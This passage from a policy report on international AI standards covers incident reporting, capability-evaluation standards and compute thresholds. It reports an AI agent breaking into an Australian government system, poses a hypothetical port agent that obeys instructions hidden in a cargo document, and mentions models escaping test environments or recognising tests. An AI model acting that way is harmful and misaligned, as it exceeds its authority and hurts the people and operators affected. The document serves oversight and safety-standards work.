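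Existing reporting duties would probably not have helped. Nobody was hurt, and the agent broke into someone else's system rather than deceiving OpenAI, so the incident does not seem to fit SB 53's definition. Even if it did, the report would have gone to California. If a common standard had covered any break-in by an AI agent and given the developer fifteen days from discovery to tell the affected government, OpenAI would have had to write to Australia by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The standard could also require each country to name an office that reads such messages around the clock. Neither rule would require anyone to disclose sensitive information in advance.

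### What companies tell each other

Developers often learn of a weakness before any government does, and other developers' models may share it. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about such risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in its pilot. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards, and threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

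The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive. They may use it to improve their tests or repair their own systems, for example, but not to gain a commercial advantage. They may also use it to inform internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures. The list doesn't include outside standards, so a member that wanted to cite another company's weakness in a standards committee would probably need that company's permission.

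Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agreement works. The Forum reports that shared information led to concrete safety improvements in the first year, but gives no examples in its May 2026 brief. The Future of Life Institute had earlier found it unclear how the agreement was used in detail, and saw no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. The Forum wants to bring in more developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

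The brief also distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In the Forum's terms, information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice from a company to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is the work of containing the damage, which the company's own staff usually lead. The Forum would keep near misses out of mandatory reports and send them through voluntary channels, so that regulators don't miss serious cases among many minor ones.

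The companies that wrote these proposals would have to follow any reporting rules, so they have an interest in narrow ones. A near miss can be the best evidence for a standard, since it shows how a safeguard failed before anyone was hurt. If developers share near misses only with each other, a standards committee will never see them. As a compromise, regulators could receive yearly counts of near misses by type, without company names.

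The Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. This is a reasonable concern, but if an exemption is too broad, a company could avoid reporting an incident to a regulator by sharing it with the Forum first. A law could specify that telling other developers about an incident does not itself create a duty to report it, while keeping any duty that the incident already triggered.

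The brief also says that deadlines should not be set on the assumption that a company already knows the root cause. The EU's follow-up reports help because the company can send the basic facts first and explain them later.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have no shared regulator and no agreement like the Forum's, but at the September summit they agreed to set up what the White House called a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

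US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed when they met again in Shenzhen that week that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement covers the use of AI and does not define what counts as an incident.

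Without a shared definition, the two governments might react very differently to the same event. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack if the two lack shared criteria. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, it could easily look like espionage.

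A definition and a list of contact points would be a modest first task for the dialogue, since neither requires a country to reveal what its models can do. Alerts reveal more. A government may hesitate to warn the other side that a model escaped its test environment, because the warning would show that the model was capable of escaping. The countries could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short first message that gives only the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped and whom to call.

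The U.S. and Chinese governments also plan to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

### One incident in three versions

Suppose several countries have adopted a common incident-reporting form. A shipping company uses an AI agent to schedule the cranes at a container port. Someone hides instructions in a cargo document, and the agent follows them and halts the cranes for six hours, though nobody is hurt. The developer discovers that the same trick works on every copy of the model and expects the fix to take three weeks.

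The developer fills in the whole form for its home regulator, which then prepares shorter versions for partner governments and the public:

| Part of the form | Public | Partner governments | Home regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent followed hidden instructions and interrupted a customer's business | The agent halted a port's cranes for six hours | A full timeline with the agent's logs |
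| Who was affected | A transport company | The country and the type of port system | The customer's name and its set-up |
| The weakness | Agents may obey instructions hidden in documents | The type of document, and signs of an attack that operators can look for | The exact instructions and the reason the safeguards failed |
| The model | Its name | Its name and the versions affected | Also any unreleased models with the same weakness |
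| What to do | Have a person approve the agent's actions until a fix is ready | Temporary protections and the expected date of the fix | Test results showing whether the fix works |

A partner government can use its version to warn its own ports. It doesn't need the exact instructions, which would let anyone who obtained them repeat the attack. But the government of the country where the port is located is in much the same position as Australia's, and should receive the customer's name and enough of the logs to investigate.

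Attackers can learn from the public version that a trick of this kind works. The regulator should still publish it before the fix, because users need to know that they should supervise their agents, and hidden instructions are already a familiar type of attack. The regulator has to be careful about small details. If local newspapers reported that a port's cranes stopped for six hours, including the length of the outage in the public version would be enough to identify the customer.

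After three weeks, the exact instructions no longer work on the repaired model, but they may work on other companies' models. The developer should therefore send them to those companies before anyone publishes them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers this kind of weakness, but a developer outside the Forum would need to be told about it another way.

If the port were in a rival country, that country's government would need a message within hours, well before the regulator had finished any of the three versions. The message could state that an AI agent halted the cranes, that the sender's government did not order it, and that the developer has shut the agent down. It could also name an official to call.

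A standards committee needs even less detail about any single case. If regulators in several countries recorded hidden-instruction attacks under the same heading, they could give the committee yearly counts of how often requiring a person's approval had stopped the damage. The committee could use those counts to decide whether to require human approval for agents that control physical equipment, without seeing the individual reports.

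## Standards for testing dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as weapons development or a cyberattack. Unlike counts of past attacks, they can reveal a problem before the model is released. They are harder to standardise than incident forms because laboratories must agree on test details to get comparable results, and some of those details could help an attacker or a rival developer.

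### What a test standard has to fix

In July 2026, the British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, had a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, attack a simulated company network. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. According to TechInformed, the model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

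That result means little until the reader knows more about the test. A standard would have to settle six matters:

- The threat: Kimi K3 started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. Breaking in from outside, or evading an alert security team, would be a different test.
- The tasks: Testers have to agree on what the model must do and how hard it should be.
- The elicitation effort: They can give a model tools, improve its instructions, allow it more computation or switch off its safeguards.
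- The scoring: Kimi K3 succeeded in 10% of its attempts. Under "pass@10", a common rule that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, it would get full marks.
- The human baseline: Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, records how long the first human team took to solve each one. Some took under ten minutes and others many hours.
- The uncertainty: One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

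A committee can publish much of this:

| Part of the test | Usually safe to publish | Often restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker's skill and resources, and the type of harm | Intelligence about particular groups or targets |
| Tasks | Their number, type and difficulty, and how experts checked them | The questions and answers |
| Elicitation | The computing budget, number of attempts and types of tool | Detailed prompts, fine-tuning methods and ways around safeguards |
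| Scoring | The formula, and how often an automatic grader agrees with people | Marking guides that describe a correct dangerous answer |
| Human baseline | Who took part, for how long, and their overall scores | Their answers to dangerous questions |
| Uncertainty | The number of attempts and the range of error | Nothing |

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian institute wrote for a series by Network members, similarly recommends publishing as much as possible by default. The exceptions are dangerous datasets, findings that would help people bypass safeguards, and test items that future models might train on.

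### Why testers keep parts of a test secret

The last of these exceptions applies even to a harmless test. Once testers publish questions and answers, developers may collect them with the rest of the web and train new models on them, even without intending to cheat. A model can then score well by recalling the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem. Some testers add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find and remove the test, but ISED notes that it is difficult to keep any public text out of training data. Developers can also generate thousands of similar questions from a published set, so withholding a handful of items is not enough. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion.

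Elicitation methods are sensitive because they can improve a model's performance without changing the model. The report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives a harmless example. On 33 questions about laboratory work with DNA, o1 scored below human experts when it answered each question once. It matched them when testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. Every developer knows this technique, but a rival that learned an equally effective unpublished one could use it in its own products.

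A standard can partly avoid this problem by specifying effort instead of technique. It might require a certain number of attempts and days of work by specialists, and let the specialists choose the prompts. Results would then be somewhat less comparable, because one team may be better at elicitation than another.

A test with automatic scoring can also help someone build the ability it measures. A developer could run it after each round of training and keep the changes that raised the score. The marking guide may be more useful for this than the questions, because it describes what a good answer contains. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could also point competitors or malicious actors towards research they had not considered promising. An average over many tasks reveals less than a list of the tasks that a model nearly solved.

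### How the subject changes what testers can share

For tests of bias or language coverage, the main worry is usually that the questions will end up in models' training data. Knowing that a model answers worse in Kiswahili than in English rarely helps an attacker. Institutes can exchange whole datasets while withholding some new questions. But some language tests check whether a model's safeguards still work when prompts are translated, and these tests include prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

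Cyber tests vary more in how sensitive they are. Puzzles from public hacking competitions teach skills that many students already learn, so publishing them does little extra harm. A test built around an unfixed flaw in real software is much more sensitive, at least until the maker fixes the flaw and customers install the update.

Nobody can release a similar fix for human biology. A test question about handling a dangerous pathogen, together with its correct answer, may remain useful to an attacker for decades. In tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, the facts needed to mark an answer may also be secret by law. A private company may be unable to tell whether its model's answer about a weapon is right, and would then need the government's help to score its own test.

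### The Network's joint tests

The Network has published three joint exercises, mostly using public material:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore and United Kingdom |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks |
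| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several, without their names |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | About 700 prompts, translated from English | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 public hacking tasks |

The November pilot shows most clearly why a standard needs so much detail. Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes. Singapore measured 89.9% correct, while Britain and the United States measured about 95% and 96%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

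The British and American institutes deliberately used different prompts on a reading test. The model scored 73.3% with the British institute's basic instructions and 82.7% with prompts the American institute had spent longer refining. A nine-point gap could determine whether a model crosses a threshold that brings extra duties.

The institutes could share everything in the pilot because the model's weights and the benchmarks were public, so the pilot offers little evidence that they would share sensitive tests as freely. They accepted that at least two of the benchmarks were probably "saturated", meaning that leading models scored too high to be told apart, but this did not matter for practising a joint method.

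The second exercise tested whether results change with the language of a test (Singapore AISI, 2025). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Most results came from a single run, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. The institutes posted the datasets online, so other testers could reuse them. They named both models but did not reveal which model earned which scores, so the exercise did not become a public ranking of the two companies.

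The third exercise used more realistic tasks, but its grading was less reliable. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of fraud and leak tasks and the other in about 23%. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The graders tended to be too lenient, so a standard that relied on them alone could pass unsafe agents.

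The British and Australian institutes and the European AI Office also ran two open models on hacking tasks, normally ten times each. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting they changed. Extra computation made little difference, and the gains levelled off before one million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). However, the British institute's work from 2026 shows that a higher limit can change results considerably. The findings do not conflict, because the models and tasks differed, but they suggest that a fixed minimum in the committee's draft rule about the simulated company network could be generous for one generation of models and too low for the next. The committee could instead require testers to keep raising the limit until the success rate stops improving or the cost reaches a stated amount. This rule would not reveal any model's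 score.

None of the three exercises covered biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the models named in the first two were already public. The United States did not take part in the third, although US testers had written the version of Cybench that the others used. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks, but most of the other tasks came from existing public sets.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. No public record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya designed tasks, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues caution that reports may omit some work and that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles.

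How countries divide the work still matters for a shared standard. A country that only translates prompts and labels answers learns less about whether a test works than one that runs it. The automatic graders did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could best notice errors in Kiswahili, but Kenya did not control the grading tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Direct access would be easy to provide for open models, but a developer might refuse to give it to ten governments for an unreleased model.

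### The July 2026 guidance

The Network, which abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Its most precise advice is about avoiding inflated scores. Testers often adjust prompts until a model does better. If they adjust them on the same questions they use for the final result, they may only have found prompts that suit those questions. The document therefore suggests dividing a test into three separate sets:

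- two to five items for getting to know how the model behaves
- 70 to 80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20 to 30% for the reported result, which testers should not look at beforehand

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items matters more. This is a problem for secret tests, which are often small. The British institute had 32 private cyber tasks when it tested o1, so a final set of 20 to 30% would have contained only six to ten. It avoided the problem by adjusting its agent on a separate group of tasks in the same format. A standard could recommend this approach, with public tasks for the adjustments and private ones for the result.

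NAAIMES recommends that testers always score models in the same way but allows the prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. Testers should also:

- run each item several times and report a range of error
- record whether safeguards were on, and how much reasoning the model could do
- compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample
- watch for models that look up answers online or behave differently because they recognise a test

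Anyone can publish and follow these rules, because they contain no dangerous questions. But the document does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests that need specialist judgement, or "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Much of the testing for cyber and biological dangers relies on these methods. The document also does not explain how to build a test or interpret the result. It is a sound basis for a general testing standard, but a committee would have to add most of what is specific to dangerous capabilities.

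Some of those additions may come from the Network. In February 2026, UK AISI listed testing whole AI systems, rather than models alone, as an open question. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives particular attention to agents in the next round of work.

American influence on the document could make it harder to turn into an international standard. It refers readers to a NIST draft for many details. In February, CAISI (2026) wrote that the Network's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that it would continue to advocate for US interests in the discussions. The technical advice may still be good, but Chinese delegates to SC 42 did not help draft the document and are likely to want to revise it before they vote for it.

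### Joint tests by the American and British institutes

The two institutes cooperated more closely than the whole Network when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. UK AISI published the Claude evaluation on 19 November 2024. According to the December report on o1, each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and interpretations. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release.

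To test cyber abilities, the American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the public Cybench puzzles. o1 solved 45%, and the best of the other models tested solved 35%. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency read transcripts to judge how realistic the tasks were. The British institute used 47 tasks, 15 from public sources and 32 private. o1 solved 79% of the easiest tasks, and the best comparison model solved 90%. The report describes several sample tasks in a sentence each and states the skill level they require, which gives readers some idea of the test without the full instructions.

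In the joint report on o1, the American institute published the model's biology results on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research, while the British institute wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Partners in a joint report can therefore disclose different amounts, which makes it easier for governments with different rules to work together. But readers could not tell whether the unpublished British findings agreed with the American ones.

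US AISI and UK AISI also caution that their results might understate o1's abilities. The early version had trouble using software tools, and the testers had limited time to find better methods. They also spent much less on the model's attempts than hiring a person for the same tasks would have cost. A standard can address this by setting a minimum period of access and requiring testers to report their spending. Sharing these details isn't dangerous, but a developer may object to a minimum period because it can delay a release.

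The later test of Kimi K3 was easier to publish because customers could already use the model. Besides the simulated network, the institutes used 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. The Decoder reports that the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. According to UK AISI's summary of the joint result, Kimi K3 trailed leading closed American models in cyber capability.

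The American institute gained access to more models in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support tests before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Because these agreements are with the American institute, the British one would still need its own access to repeat the tests.

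### How nuclear officials told Anthropic what to look for

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had to share knowledge with Anthropic, which could not receive all of it. They began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure environment. The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 21 August 2025) reported the result.

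Both partners had something to protect. The NNSA could not reveal classified facts about weapons, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They worked around this in four steps, which Anthropic describes:

1. NNSA officials used what they had learned from the year of testing to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, as opposed to energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team.
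2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

The officials could use their secret knowledge to choose the signs and check the labels without having to explain why each sign was worrying. Anthropic needed only the signs and the corrections.

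The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall. For all three figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 40% chance of flagging none of them in a sample that small. In real use, where very few conversations are harmful, the same 1% error rate could produce many more false alarms than true ones.

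The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic used it on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic took this as evidence that the classifier worked outside the laboratory, but its account omits the number of harmful conversations the classifier missed there.

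A standard for testing models' nuclear capabilities could follow the same steps, but it would have to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. The classifier only recognises dangerous conversations. The NNSA's earlier testing is closer to such a measurement, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the results. Officials who adapted the method would have to write questions that a specialist with a security clearance could mark, then report a score without the answers.

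Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A foreign institute might not receive the list, but another nuclear-armed country could ask its own weapons experts to write one.

### A biological test in three parts

A committee could use a similar division of knowledge for biology. Suppose it wants to test whether a model gives dangerous help to someone with a biology degree but no experience of weapons. It could divide the standard as follows:

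| Part | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Public method | The type of user, the broad kinds of help to test, the size of the study, the scoring formula and the rules for reporting | Anyone |
| Restricted task set | The questions, reference answers, marking guides and full transcripts | A few institutes and vetted evaluators |
| National annex | Extra scenarios based on a country's own intelligence, and the reasons for choosing them | That country's government |

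The formal standards body would vote only on the public method. The method might require an uplift study with two groups, one using the model and the internet and the other only the internet. Both would answer written questions, with no laboratory work. Experts would mark the answers without knowing which group they came from. The method would also require evaluators to run the test with safeguards on and off, since an attacker might find a way around the safeguards.

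An institute could then report, for example, that the group with the model scored 12 percentage points higher, with a range of 3 to 21 points. Without reading any of the questions, a government abroad could see that the model probably helped and that the size of the effect was uncertain.

The public text would still need care, because a detailed list of the points where beginners usually fail could serve as a guide for overcoming them. "Planning" and "solving problems" are broad enough to name as kinds of help. Biosecurity specialists should review the draft before it goes to every delegation. They could show the form of a question with an example about a harmless organism.

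Countries should report national annex results separately, because main scores that included each country's own secret scenarios would no longer be comparable. A government could publish the common result and tell the developer confidentially if the annex tests revealed a further problem. It might also tell a close ally, but publicly announcing that the annex results had changed the government's view could hint at what its intelligence services were worried about.

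The holders of the restricted set would have to replace questions that leaked or became too easy. For one round, they could test the same models on both old and new questions to see whether replacing the questions had shifted the scores.

### Checking a test whose content is secret

A developer or foreign government may object that nobody can trust a test they cannot see. The questions might contain errors, or a government might choose tasks that suit its own companies' models. Moonshot, for example, could not check any private tasks used in the evaluation that found its model weaker than American ones, even though the testers' governments had an interest in the outcome.

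The published exercises give this objection some support. Singapore's first mathematics score was more than six points too low, and the teams found the cause only by sharing code and transcripts. The o1 report puts the model's score on the British institute's "apprentice" cyber tasks at 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. The lower figure matches the score for one category of these tasks, so it may be a copying mistake. But readers cannot confirm this without the results for each task, and many of the tasks are private.

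ISED replies that evaluators can describe a secret dataset well enough for others to assess it. They can explain how they wrote and validated the questions, describe the contents in general terms, and perhaps publish artificial examples. These details would help a reader notice a badly designed test, but not a wrong answer in the marking guide or a bug in the software.

Evaluators can also use both public and private tasks, as the British institute did with o1. If a model does much better on the public tasks, it may have trained on them. If the scores are similar, outsiders have some reason to trust the private set, provided the two sets are equally difficult. The comparison works better for cyber than for biology, where publishing tasks of similar difficulty could be dangerous.

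The errors in the mathematics test suggest that letting a second team see everything is a more effective check. That team should be independent of the first and able to run the test itself, but the public need not have access. Thurnherr adds that some duplication is useful in a new field, because institutes that all use the same research can share the same mistakes. Two institutes with separate task sets could catch errors that they would miss if they shared one set.

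A second team from an allied country may not reassure a rival. China could instead build its own secret test from the same public method. Chinese and American testers could then each run their tests on the same open-weight models and compare the rankings. Matching rankings would give each side some evidence that the other's test was fair, but this evidence would be limited because a stronger model tends to do better on most tests, including ones that measure the wrong thing. The comparison would be more informative if it included models with similar general ability but different training in biology or hacking.

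Holders of cyber tests can publish old tasks once the software flaws they involve are no longer dangerous. Outsiders could then check past scores and judge how careful the testers had been. Biological and nuclear tasks may never become safe to publish, so a standard for them should require a second, independent team to repeat the test before another country relies on the result.

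## Capability and compute thresholds

A capability threshold attaches legal duties to a test result, and a compute threshold attaches them to the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on compute because developers can forecast it before they have a model to test. Either kind of threshold can be stated publicly in one sentence, but a committee choosing the number would want confidential information about how efficiently companies train their models and what their unreleased models can do.

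### What the two compute thresholds cover

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to safety duties in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in California. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer begins training a model above the threshold. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

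A compute threshold also needs a rule for which compute counts. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53's total includes compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The definition does not mention the compute behind a stronger model whose answers a developer uses as training data, so distillation could produce a capable model with a small total.

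A regulator setting a compute threshold has to know how capability grows with compute and how fast that relationship is changing. Anyone can test a released model, so often the only missing figure is how much compute the developer used to train it. Companies keep that figure secret because it would show competitors how efficiently they train. A company that learned a rival had matched its model with a third of the compute would know that better methods existed and were worth looking for.

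The California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year. A compute threshold meets two of the review's aims, because it is simple and developers can apply it before training. It does poorly on verification, because outsiders depend on the developer for the figure. A capability test has roughly the opposite strengths. The definitions must also reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so California might adopt a threshold chosen by an international committee even if it was mistaken.

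The review could raise or lower the threshold, depending on what the threshold is for. Orrick expected more models to cross 10²⁶ as computing power grew, which would extend a law meant for a few well-resourced companies to many others. A regulator worried about this would raise the threshold, but one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it, because developers learn to produce the same ability with less compute.

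### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. As b rises, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability C. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models and that k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

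At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. After roughly 15 months it would fall below the EU's threshold as well as California's. The result is very sensitive to the rate, however, and the range that Ho and colleagues give runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
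|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate, which put the gain at about threefold. The range is so wide mainly because of k. To measure k, researchers need several models that one company trained the same way at different sizes, and the compute for each. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the LLaMA 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. A dozen models from one company are weak evidence for setting an international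 threshold. Other developers could narrow the range a lot by supplying their own values of k, without naming a model or giving its score.

The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which may not be true. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. It considers mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The design saves almost no compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, the formula underestimates the compute a small developer would need to reproduce a frontier model's abilities. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would help show whether they do.

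### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December, Anthropic released some of the missing evidence. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

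When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds. Anthropic's disclosure is more credible because it revealed a commercial secret to argue for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

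The disclosure also bears on the sixfold estimate of the yearly efficiency gain. If outsiders overstate how much compute recent models used, they will attribute progress to compute when it came from better methods, and their estimate will be too low. Correcting the figures for one company's models might not change the average much, but nobody knows whether outsiders have made the same error about OpenAI's or Google's models.

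The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions, which may include the models a regulator cares about most. The next day, backslashN (2026) started a forum thread in *backslashN's Shortform*, calling the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters might be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statement shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some frontier models, but not whether it misses the most dangerous ones.

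#### Measuring the model instead of the compute

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Under the proposal, each company would stop at an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would not go out of date each time somebody found a more efficient way to train.

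Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and can add a great deal of capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. The companies also measure loss on different texts, so a committee could not compare their figures without first agreeing on a common text and keeping it out of the training data.

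### The evidence behind a capability threshold

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, rather than by proxies such as training compute. Developers already include such thresholds in their safety frameworks. In a technical report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

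A committee setting a capability threshold for weapons risks would have to decide how much help a model may give an attacker. Suppose a test finds that a model raises novices' success at a simulated weapons task. To relate that result to real harm, the committee needs a threat model, meaning an account of who might attack, how, and what stops them now. It also needs results from unreleased models, because a threshold based only on released ones may already be out of date when the committee adopts it.

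If 20 people a year try to build a certain weapon, and a model raises their chance of success from 1% without AI to 1.5%, the expected result is one extra success every ten years. If 100 people try each year, it is one every two years. This rough estimate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the model's test result, but the intelligence services that estimate that number will rarely share it.

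The committee can publish the formula and the test result without the secret number, and each government can then enter its own estimate of attempts. The step from 1% to 1.5% is the weakest part, because success in a simulation may not carry over to a real laboratory. No country's secret information would resolve that uncertainty, so the committee should state the assumption openly and give a range.

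#### When companies hold nearly all the evidence

Thresholds for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, are even harder to set. In November 2026, a report for California recommended giving the state power to cap the development and use of such systems, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). To set a cap, officials would need to know how much of a company's research its AI already does, and they can't learn this by testing a released model.

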